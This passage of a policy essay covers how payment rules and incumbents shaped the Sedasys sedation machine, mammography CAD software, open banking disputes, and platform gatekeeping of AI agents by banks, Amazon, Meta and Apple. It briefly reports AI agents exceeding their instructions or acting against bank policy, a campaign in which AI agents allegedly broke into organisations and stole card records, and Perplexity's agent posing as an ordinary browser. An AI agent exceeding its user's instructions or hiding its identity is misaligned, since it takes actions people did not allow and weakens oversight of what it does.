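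The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the main trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the usual sedation. Patients in the usual sedation group received an older sedative and a painkiller from a nurse under the gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure combined how far and for how long a patient's oxygen fell below a safe level, so a lower score is better.

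| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy: average oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Colonoscopy: patients with an oxygen drop | 5% | 15% |
| Stomach examination: average oxygen score | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Stomach examination: patients with an oxygen drop | 12% | 17% |
| All adverse events | 34 | 48 |

The difference in oxygen scores could have been due to chance for the stomach examination, but this was very unlikely for colonoscopy. Sedasys patients also recovered faster. However, the machine more often put patients into deeper sedation than intended, and some briefly did not respond even to pain. Because the trial compared Sedasys with nurses rather than anaesthesiologists, it couldn't show that the machine was as safe as a specialist. The comparison was still fair for hospitals like ProMedica Toledo in Ohio, where doctors usually sedated their own patients because anaesthesiologists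 were scarce.

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for fairly healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be on site to respond to an emergency. By then the specialists' society had stopped opposing approval and was pressing for restrictive guidelines. The condition served their interests, but it also addressed the deep sedation that the trial had found, and evidence could end it. The FDA ordered two studies:

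- In 866 patients, the team had to respond to every alarm. A single confirmed failure would keep the restriction in place.
- In 7,430 patients, anaesthesia professionals could make at most one rescue, and only if poor training had not caused it. This would show with 99 percent confidence that such rescues were needed less than once in a thousand cases.

FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, because Johnson & Johnson took the machine off the market in March 2016. Only four American hospitals had been using it. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle alone had used it in more than 8,000 procedures, more than the larger study required, so collecting the evidence would have been feasible with a few more years of sales.

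Payment rules gave hospitals little reason to buy the Sedasys sedation machine. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024) reports that disposables for the machine cost $150 to $200 a patient, while an anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000. But insurers paid the hospital one bundled fee for the colonoscopy and paid the anaesthesia provider separately, so a hospital using the machine would have to cover the disposables without saving the provider's fee.

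| Per colonoscopy | Anaesthesia provider | Sedasys |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's separate anaesthesia fee | $600 | $0 |
| Hospital's extra cost for disposables | $0 | $175 |
| Total cost | $600 | $175 |

The machine saved $425 overall, but the insurer kept the whole saving and the hospital paid $175 more, on top of up to $200,000 for the machine. ProMedica hoped faster recovery would let it add two or three procedures to the 15 a day in each room, which could have made up for this. Disposables for 17 or 18 patients would cost about $3,000 a day, so each extra procedure would have had to earn the hospital at least $1,000 beyond its other costs.

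The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* lists the anaesthesiologists' opposition among the causes of Sedasys's failure. Their lobbying may have contributed to the four years between the panel's vote and the approval, though the FDA also had its own safety concerns. In the end, their opposition probably mattered less than payment. Andrew Ross of Virginia Mason said the company had told his hospital that the decision was "driven purely by economics". The billing rules that hurt Sedasys predated the machine, so anaesthesiologists did not have to lobby for them. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* also lists the design as a cause, since the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, and was slow for short examinations. In 2015 the company also had to recall the machines because hospitals' disinfectants were damaging the plastic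 of the control unit.

### Computer-aided mammography

By contrast, software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays spread after Medicare began paying extra for it. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system in 1998, but by 2001 fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms used CAD. Congress then included a payment for it in a large spending bill. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the extra fee as $15, while Diagnostic Imaging's *More CAD firms reach market as prospects for adoption grow* put Medicare's rate at $17.74 from January 2002, which added about a quarter to the $69 Medicare had been paying for a screening mammogram. By 2008, 74 percent of screening mammograms in Medicare used CAD.

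The established group that gained most was the equipment industry. Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2000 that General Electric, Fischer Imaging and the Susan G. Komen foundation, a breast cancer charity, backed a related proposal to pay 50 percent more for digital mammograms than for film. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed it. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, warned Congress that corporate interests would seem to be deciding what was medically appropriate. Congress passed higher payments for digital mammograms in the same law as the CAD fee. The College had asked for independent evidence before payment, and patients would have been better off if Congress had applied that standard to CAD.

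*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covers 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. NIH's summary, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), reports that with CAD, clinics recalled 32 percent more women for further tests and performed 20 percent more biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. For each cancer the software marked, a radiologist had to dismiss about 2,000 false marks. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer diagnosed through CAD came with 156 needless recalls and 14 needless biopsies.

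In 2015, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, the research network behind the 2007 study, addressed an objection that supporters could raise, that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
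| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers caught, among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. The consortium did not assign CAD at random, so clinics may have used it on harder cases. The result for the 107 radiologists also comes from a subgroup. But a tool that cost more than $400 million a year, and that insurers paid for on most American mammograms, should have shown some benefit in a sample this large.

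The software may have been more useful in Britain, where clinics normally had two people read each mammogram and it could have saved one reader's time. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography (2008)* reports a trial in England with 31,057 women that compared two readers with one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD). Both methods found nearly the same share of the cancers, about 87 percent, though CAD led to slightly more recalls. American clinics mostly had one reader already, so Medicare paid them to add the software without saving a reader's time.

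Newer AI does much better than CAD did. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readers or to a system in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Follow-up results in 2026 showed 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group. That difference could be chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI method was no worse.

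American clinics have less to gain from this kind of AI because they don't use a second reader whose work it could save. Since 2017 the billing codes for mammograms have also included any computer-aided detection (CAD) in the basic price, so a clinic that buys a modern AI reader gets no extra fee for it. Some clinics charge women about $40 for an AI reading, so those who can pay get it first. Medicare previously paid separately for CAD for 15 years without requiring clinics to show that it found more cancers. It could pay for AI readings for a limited period and require clinics to report the cancers found, the cancers missed and the false alarms. It would keep paying only if the Swedish results hold up in American clinics.

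## Banks, fintech firms and access to customer accounts

Most of the savings from Sedasys went to somebody else because of billing rules that predated it. Start-ups in finance face a harder version of this problem, because they often depend on the systems of the companies they hope to take customers from. Fintechs, firms that offer payments, loans or accounts through software, have been fighting banks over access for more than 20 years, so the results are easier to see than for robotaxis.

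A new financial firm usually needs three things that others control.

| What the firm needs | Who controls it | What the firm does without it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank licence, or charter | Bank regulators | Works through a partner bank, which holds the customers' deposits |
| Access to payment systems | The central bank and the system's existing members | Pays a member bank to move its money, and stops if that bank ends the contract |
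| Customers' account data | Each customer's own bank | Guesses at a borrower's income, or asks for paper statements |

Countries differ on who can hold an account at the central bank. Custodia, a Wyoming bank that specialises in digital assets, applied for an account at the Federal Reserve in 2020. The Fed refused in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld its right to refuse in 2025. The Bank of England began letting payment companies that are not banks hold accounts in 2017, and the money transfer firm now called Wise joined Britain's instant payment system directly the next year.

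### Two ways into a bank account

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to see her spending. In the older method, screen scraping, she types her bank username and password into the app, which logs in to the bank's website as her and copies what it finds. Often a data aggregator such as Plaid, which connects thousands of apps to banks, does this for the app.

With a dedicated connection, the app sends her to the bank's login page instead. She signs in and approves the request, and the bank gives the app a token, a digital key that gives it access only to the data she agreed to share. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that American banks are moving to this method but that scraping remains common.

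The difference between scraping and token-based access matters most when something goes wrong. If thieves break into a scraping app with 500,000 users, they may get 500,000 working passwords, which they can usually use to send money as well as see balances. If the app held only tokens for reading transactions, the thieves could read those transactions until the bank cancelled the tokens, which it could do in minutes without any customer changing a password. Tokens also let the bank see which company is requesting data, whereas with scraping it has difficulty telling an app from a thief or the customer.

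The banks are right that scraping is hazardous, and a fintech can remove the hazard by changing its method. But that doesn't settle who should pay for the safer method, which is what most of the American dispute has been about.

### The American rule and the price of data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects bank customers, did not finish the rule to implement this right until October 2024. The rule would have required banks to share balances, transactions, upcoming bills and the details needed to start a payment, free of charge, with any company the customer authorised. RegReport's *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024) lists deadlines from April 2026 for the largest institutions to April 2030 for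 the smallest ones covered.

American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, sued within hours. PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* summarises opponents' arguments that Congress meant the information for consumers themselves, not for fintechs and aggregators, and that sharing it on this scale would put it at risk.

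The CFPB then changed its position twice in a few months. Under the Trump administration, it asked the court to strike down its own rule. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told aggregators that it planned to charge them for data. Fintech and cryptocurrency companies protested in what JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* calls a short but apparently effective campaign, and the CFPB asked the court to pause the case so that it could rewrite the rule. It still would not defend the existing rule, so a fintech trade association did, largely because the rule barred banks from charging for data, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*.

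Forbes reported that JPMorgan's proposed prices would have cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. The bank argued that aggregators were burdening its systems for their own purposes. CNBC described an internal memo in which JPMorgan counted 1.89 billion data requests in June 2025 and said that customers had initiated only 13 percent of them. By November, JPMorgan had signed paid agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95 percent of the requests, on terms that neither side published in full.

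Meanwhile, a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its powers. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect, although American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) found that large banks were building dedicated connections anyway. In August, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that a replacement had gone to the White House for review, but its text was not yet public. The agency was expected to let banks charge for requests beyond a certain number of free ones. In Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), experts predicted that either banks or fintechs would sue, depending on the fees.

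The details of how banks price access to customer accounts matter for AI. Suppose a bank answers 30 requests per customer each month for free and charges one cent for each request after that.

| Service | Requests a month | Monthly charge per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Lender checking income once | 1 | $0 |
| Budgeting app updating four times a day | 120 | $0.90 |
| AI agent checking every ten minutes | 4,320 | $42.90 |

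The fee would be negligible for the lender, and the budgeting app might remain viable, but few people would pay $42.90 a month for an agent that watches for fraud or overdrafts. The fee schedule would therefore determine which financial uses of AI reach the public first, even if nobody intended it to. Developers could lower their fees by making fewer requests, and the bank does have computing costs to cover. A fair test would be to compare the charge with the bank's actual cost of answering a request, which an outside auditor could check.

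The CFPB has also asked who may request customer data. DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025) describes one option, which would limit access to representatives with a legal duty to act in the customer's best interest. Most AI companies accept no such duty, so this option could shut out their agents regardless of their safety record. It would also address a risk that an agent may recommend borrowing because its maker earns commission on loans. A company could meet the condition by accepting the duty, and would lose little besides the commission.

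New York legislators have proposed a bill that goes further than the 2024 rule. It would ban fees, cover small businesses as well as consumers, and fine firms up to $10,000 per violation. The bill was in committee in June 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor warns that federal banking law might override a state ban on fees. It also notes that the Kentucky order restrains only the CFPB, so state officials might try to enforce the federal rule themselves.

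### What happened when Britain ordered banks to open up

Britain treated the same question as a competition issue. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only 3 percent of personal customers changed banks in a year, which gave the established banks little reason to improve. In 2017 it ordered the nine largest banks to build, at their own expense, a common standard for sharing account data and starting payments. The system opened in January 2018. Banks had to provide the basic connections for free, and the companies using them needed authorisation or registration from the financial regulator.

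By July 2025 more than 15 million people and businesses were using open banking in Britain. That is evidence that the British order worked, but Americans adopted similar services without one. The CFPB estimated that at least 100 million American consumers had given another company access to their accounts before its rule was finished. The British order had more effect on how companies got access to accounts, and what they paid for it, than on whether people used the services.

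British fraud figures provide some evidence that opening accounts to hundreds of outside firms did not expose customers to mass theft. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as thieves using stolen card details or logins, were £732 million in 2017 and £722 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose from £236 million to £451 million, but scammers can use any kind of bank transfer, so the increase is weak evidence about data sharing. These are national totals, so improvements elsewhere could have offset a problem among open banking users.

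### Who may become a bank

Walmart applied in 2005 to open an industrial bank in Utah. It said it wanted to process its own card and cheque payments more cheaply and would not open branches. Community banks, unions and grocers opposed it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) received more than 13,000 letters about the application. In 2006 the FDIC suspended decisions on all such applications for six months, then extended the freeze for commercial companies by a year. Walmart withdrew in March 2007.

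The opponents had a serious point. The Federal Reserve supervises most companies that own banks, but not the owners of industrial banks, and a retailer in trouble might press its bank for loans. But the same point applied to Target, a rival retailer that already owned an industrial bank in Utah, and the freeze did not affect existing banks. Yandle's warning signs include this kind of exemption for existing firms.

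Although opponents kept Walmart from running its own bank, which regulators would have examined directly, it now backs One, an app that offers accounts through a partner bank, Coastal Community Bank.

The current contest is over stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, conditionally approved five trust banks for digital asset companies, including the stablecoin issuers Circle and Paxos. A trust bank can look after customers' assets but doesn't take insured deposits. Bank trade groups objected that the companies would gain the prestige of a national charter without a full bank's obligations. Some customers may assume that their money is insured. A clear warning would be a less burdensome remedy than refusing the charters, which would also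 prevent federal examiners from supervising the companies.

Banks have fought hardest over whether stablecoins can pay interest. A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, buys government debt with it and keeps the interest. If it passed that interest on, customers would have a reason to move money out of bank accounts that pay almost nothing. The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law of July 2025, bars issuers from paying interest to holders. It does not clearly stop an exchange such as Coinbase from paying "rewards" out of the money it gets from an issuer, and banks have since lobbied to close that gap. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a wider cryptocurrency bill, partly over limits on rewards, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote.

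Banks argue publicly that they would make fewer loans if they lost deposits. They often cite $6.6 trillion in deposits at risk, a figure from a committee of financial executives that advises the Treasury. The figure measures the deposits customers could move, not how much they would move. Much of the money would also return to banks, because whoever sells government debt to a stablecoin issuer has to put the proceeds somewhere. Small banks could still lose deposits if the money returned only to large ones. The GENIUS Act's rules on reserves make stablecoins safer to hold, but its ban on interest does not.

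### Where the money went at Synapse

The collapse of Synapse in 2024 is the strongest evidence for the banks' warnings. Synapse linked apps such as Yotta to small banks that held customers' money. Customers saw their balances in the app, but the bank often kept the money in one large pooled account and relied on Synapse's software to record whose money was in it.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in May its partner banks lost access to its records. More than 100,000 people could not access about $265 million. The bankruptcy trustee, former FDIC head Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Deposit insurance did not cover the gap because it pays when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. Yotta said banks later offered 13,725 of its customers a total of $11.8 million on deposits of $64.9 million.

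Synapse's failure is a weak argument for keeping fintechs out of banking, because Synapse was not supervised as a bank. It did a bank's most important job, keeping track of how much was owed to whom, but no bank examiner routinely inspected its books. If Synapse had been an insured bank, examiners would have checked those records, and the FDIC would have covered each customer up to $250,000 when it failed.

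Supervision alone would not have been enough. The Federal Reserve supervised one of Synapse's partner banks, Evolve Bank & Trust, and its examiners found in 2023 that Evolve was managing its fintech partnerships badly. But the Fed did not announce an enforcement order until June 2024, after customers had lost access to their money. The lobbying against Walmart does not explain Synapse's failure either, since many fintechs would use a partner bank to avoid the cost of a charter even if every application succeeded. The failure came mainly from leaving the records with Synapse, which no regulator examined, and from the Fed's slow action against Evolve.

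In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a narrow remedy that would require banks holding pooled accounts of this kind to record each customer's balance and reconcile it every day. Any fintech with accurate books could meet that requirement, and daily reconciliation would have exposed the shortfall while it was still small. The Synapse case is also poor evidence against sharing account data, because none of the missing money left through a data connection.

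### AI agents at the login page

The old dispute about passwords came back in 2026, when large technology companies began selling AI agents that handle everyday tasks. Meta launched one, Muse, in September. Its users can connect their accounts through Plaid for advice on balances, spending and investments. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the bank would not let in outside agents because "You don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026).

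JPMorgan's policy is narrower than that remark. The bank told Hong that it blocks agents that obtain customers' banking passwords but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. Putting these dedicated connections ahead of password-based scraping is the right order on safety grounds, and also the profitable one, since the aggregators that use them have agreed to pay JPMorgan. A regulator could separate the two motives by letting banks block password sharing only if they offer a safe connection at cost. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would instead stop banks from refusing scrapers when customers have not opted out, which would protect competition by keeping the riskier method in use.

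There is still little evidence that customers' own agents have caused harm. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have detected agents in customer accounts or attempting transactions against bank policy. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents seemed to exceed their instructions, but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The best-documented harm came from criminals. A Cloud Security Alliance note in September described a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

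Blocking Muse would not have stopped those thieves. Still, a bank that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's has good reason to refuse both. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer service software, are developing a standard called Poppy that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. If it works, banks would no longer have that reason to refuse all agents.

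Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Suppose a customer's agent moves $10,000 from a savings account paying 0.4 percent to a fund paying 3.6 percent. She gains $320 a year, and the bank has to replace $10,000 of very cheap funding. If 100,000 customers did the same, the bank would lose roughly $32 million a year, even if the agents never made a mistake. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that agents could cut global bank profits by up to $170 billion if banks do not adapt (OECD, *McKinsey Warns Agentic AI Could Cut Global Bank Profits by $170 Billion*, 2025).

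The same behaviour creates a risk of bank runs as well as lost profit. Agents that chase the best rate would act like deposit brokers, who place other people's money with banks and can move it quickly. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. Those customers had to read the news and decide for themselves, whereas many agents running on the same model might all decide in the same minute. Regulators could limit how much an agent may move in a day, which would slow a run but still let the customer earn her $320.

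In August 2026, Scalable Capital, a German investment platform with a banking licence, took a more open approach by letting customers use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to study their portfolios and place trades. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. It is not surprising that Scalable opened up first, since a trading platform benefits when its customers trade, while an ordinary bank benefits when they leave their money where it is. Scalable's limits are still sensible, and it could relax them one at a time as it learns how often customers reject the trades an assistant proposes.

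### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Some banks accept that customers will use agents and are now deciding who pays for mistakes. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes Wells Fargo terms that take effect on 24 November 2026. If a customer gives an AI system their login or permission to make transactions, the bank treats the system's transactions as the customer's own, even when the system misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer law requires otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether the instruction was valid. Citibank has made a similar change, PNC has restricted unauthorised AI payments, and Bank of America has warned customers not to share their logins with AI. Like the insurers' exclusions for AI, these terms may not make anyone more careful.

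Consumer law may not do much to protect customers from losses caused by AI agents. Federal rules cap a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her means of access to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Courts have barely considered whether an AI agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the protections as murky, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on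 Customers* (2026).

Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear the cost. Britain already has a rule for payment companies that combines parts of each approach. The table shows how all three would apply if a customer told an agent to pay a $200 bill and it sent $2,000.

| Approach | Who loses the extra $1,800 | Who has a reason to prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's terms | The customer, unless the law protects her | The customer, who can't see inside the agent |
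| Demchak's proposal | The developer | The developer, if it can pay |
| Britain's rule for licensed payment firms | The bank refunds her at once and recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault | The firm and the bank |

The British rule seems the best of the three for customers, since they don't have to sue a technology company to get their rent money back. It works because payment firms need a licence and must carry insurance or a similar guarantee, so the bank can claim the money back from them. An American bank has no such assurance about the maker of an agent, which makes its reluctance to refund the customer first easier to understand.

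All three approaches depend on knowing what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. It notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If each payment came with a signed record of the payee and maximum amount the customer had approved, the bank could block the $2,000 transfer. This would prevent more losses than any change to the contract terms.

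### Which lessons carry over to other uses of AI

The scraping dispute has a close parallel wherever AI works inside someone else's system. A hospital could let an AI agent use a doctor's login, or give it a separate account that can read only certain records, has its activity logged and can be switched off on its own. The separate account is safer for the same reasons a bank token is. As in banking, though, whoever runs the records system can profit from a good safety requirement by charging heavily for the safer account.

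Keeping newcomers out also tends to move an activity elsewhere. Walmart ended up working through a partner bank, and a person whom Illinois prevents from using an AI therapist may talk to a general chatbot instead. A regulator who refuses a use should ask where its users will go and who supervises the alternative. The British order did better because the licence, the refund rule and the common standard were ready when the connections opened or soon after, so outside firms did not have to invent their own methods.

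The record from finance applies least to fields where the harm is physical. If an agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and loses $80 each time, the errors cost an average of 0.8 cents a payment, which a developer could refund out of its fees while it improves the product. A refund cannot make up for a wrong dose of a blood thinner or a car that hits a child. Banks and fintechs can reasonably start early, refund the errors and learn from them, but a clinic that did the same would be experimenting on people it could not compensate. Even in finance, customers get refunds only if someone has the money to pay them, as Yotta's customers found.

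Financial mistakes are also unusually easy to find. The missing $1,800 shows up on the next statement, and the customer has good reason to complain. Bad legal advice often goes unnoticed, and such cases are missing from Utah's complaint counts. An AI service in law or medicine could therefore run unchecked for as long as Synapse did, and far fewer people would know they had lost something.

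## Platform owners and the admission of AI agents

Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta can keep an AI product away from hundreds of millions of people, because it often has to reach them through a phone, shop or messaging service that one of these companies owns. A bank that blocks a customer's agent closes off only the accounts it holds. Platform owners can also change their own terms of service without outside approval, whereas Uber needed New York's legislature to change the law on injury claims.

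| Means of control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The owner forbids a kind of product by contract | Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service |
| App review | Staff check each app before it enters the store | Apple rejects apps that send personal data to an outside AI without asking the user |
| Technical blocking | Servers turn away software they recognise, or the operating system withholds a function | Google kept some Android functions largely for its own AI |
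| Fees | The owner charges per message, sale or subscription | Apple takes 30 percent of most first-year subscriptions sold inside apps |
| Default settings | The owner's preferred product is there from the start | Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser |

All four companies now have their own AI assistants, which gives them a reason to disadvantage rival ones. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot subscription for $20 a month inside an iPhone app. In the first year, Apple collects $6 a month from each subscriber for a product that competes with Siri, its own assistant. If Apple also stops the chatbot from working inside other apps, the customer gets less for the same price. Platform owners can therefore raise their rivals' costs without help from a legislature.

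Platform owners also have legitimate reasons to be selective. Customers blame Apple when an iPhone app steals their photos, and a shop or messaging service is often the first to notice fraud.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity released Comet anyway and declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon says that Comet's agent looked like an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had broken a 2024 agreement to pause this kind of shopping (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's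 injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that customers' permission made no difference. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August, holding that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

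Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The lawsuit went back to the district court. Perplexity probably lost little business from the ban, because the Ninth Circuit had put the ban on hold during the appeal.

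Amazon refused Perplexity's shopping agent, citing security and privacy risks and a worse shopping experience, and complained that it had to filter out views by AI before charging advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon was upset because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024. If an agent buys a kettle, Amazon still earns its usual margin or commission, but sellers will pay less to appear at the top of a page that nobody looks at. Amazon would therefore lose advertising revenue even if the agent made no mistakes.

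The ruling does not require websites to accept AI agents, though some readers took it that way. The judges refused to enforce Amazon's ban through two hacking laws, but they did not order Amazon to serve anyone. They limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general principle about agents or liability, as Retail Insight Network reports. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. Amazon can still block any agent it recognises, and it may have other legal claims, such as breach of its terms of service. The contest will probably move from the courts to detection software, where agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block.

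### Chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp lets companies connect their software to it so that, for example, an airline can answer passengers by message. AI companies used the same connection to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from January 2026. That shut out ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and left Meta AI as the only such chatbot on the service, according to Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival AI Chatbots*. Smaller developers also lost access, including The Interaction Company, whose assistant Poke works through messaging apps.

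Meta said it banned the chatbots because they strained a system it had built for customer service. Heavy traffic can be a real problem, and a limit on messages per company would have dealt with it. But the ban covered only companies whose main product was the AI, so the airline could go on using AI to answer its passengers. A thousand messages from the airline's bot put about the same load on Meta's servers as a thousand from ChatGPT. Like the Texas truck limits, the rule depended on whether the newcomer competed with the incumbent.

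Competition authorities moved quickly by their own standards. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms there, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. By April, the Commission had concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

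Suppose Meta's fee were 5 cents a reply. A person who gets 300 replies a month would then cost the developer $15. A free chatbot could not survive that, and the fee would take three-quarters of a $20 subscription before the developer had paid for any computing. Meta AI would not face this cost, since Meta would be paying itself.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and that Meta will appeal. Meta objects that OpenAI and other very large companies now get a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some merit, because somebody has to cover the cost of the messages. But the order restores free "service messages", replies to users who have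 written first, which ordinary businesses also get free. A charge that covered Meta's costs and applied to every business would answer the complaint without singling out rivals. *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* (MLex) reports that the Commission's full decision also rejects the argument about technical strain.

Such orders, called interim measures, are rare. The Commission can impose them during an investigation if competition would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Even so, for almost five months, rivals were either shut out or paying.

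### Apple's consent rule and the missing Siri

In November 2025, Apple changed its rules for iPhone app developers. The new wording, as quoted by the Apple news site Cult of Mac, requires an app to say where it shares personal data, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first.

Apple's rule addresses a real hazard, since users often can't tell that a diary or health app passes their words to another company. A developer can comply with one clear screen. Apple followed a similar practice when it built ChatGPT into Siri, which asked users before sending a request to OpenAI. The rule does favour Apple a little, because an app that uses Apple's own on-device model sends nothing away and needs no permission, but that reflects a real difference in privacy. The rule mainly burdens inexperienced developers. In *My App Review Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum,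 a first-time developer quotes another rejection under this rule after making several fixes and can't work out what is still wrong.

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and announced that it would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Article 6(7) of that law requires the owner of a designated operating system to give outside developers free access to the same functions its own services use. Apple argues that this would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and act in any app, even though hijacked AI systems can already steal passwords and photos.

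Apple proposed a software layer, the Trusted System Agent, between outside assistants and the user's data. It wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the layer over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that Apple had simply asked for an exemption, during which other assistants would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He added that nothing in the law prevents Apple from launching new products in the EU (Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

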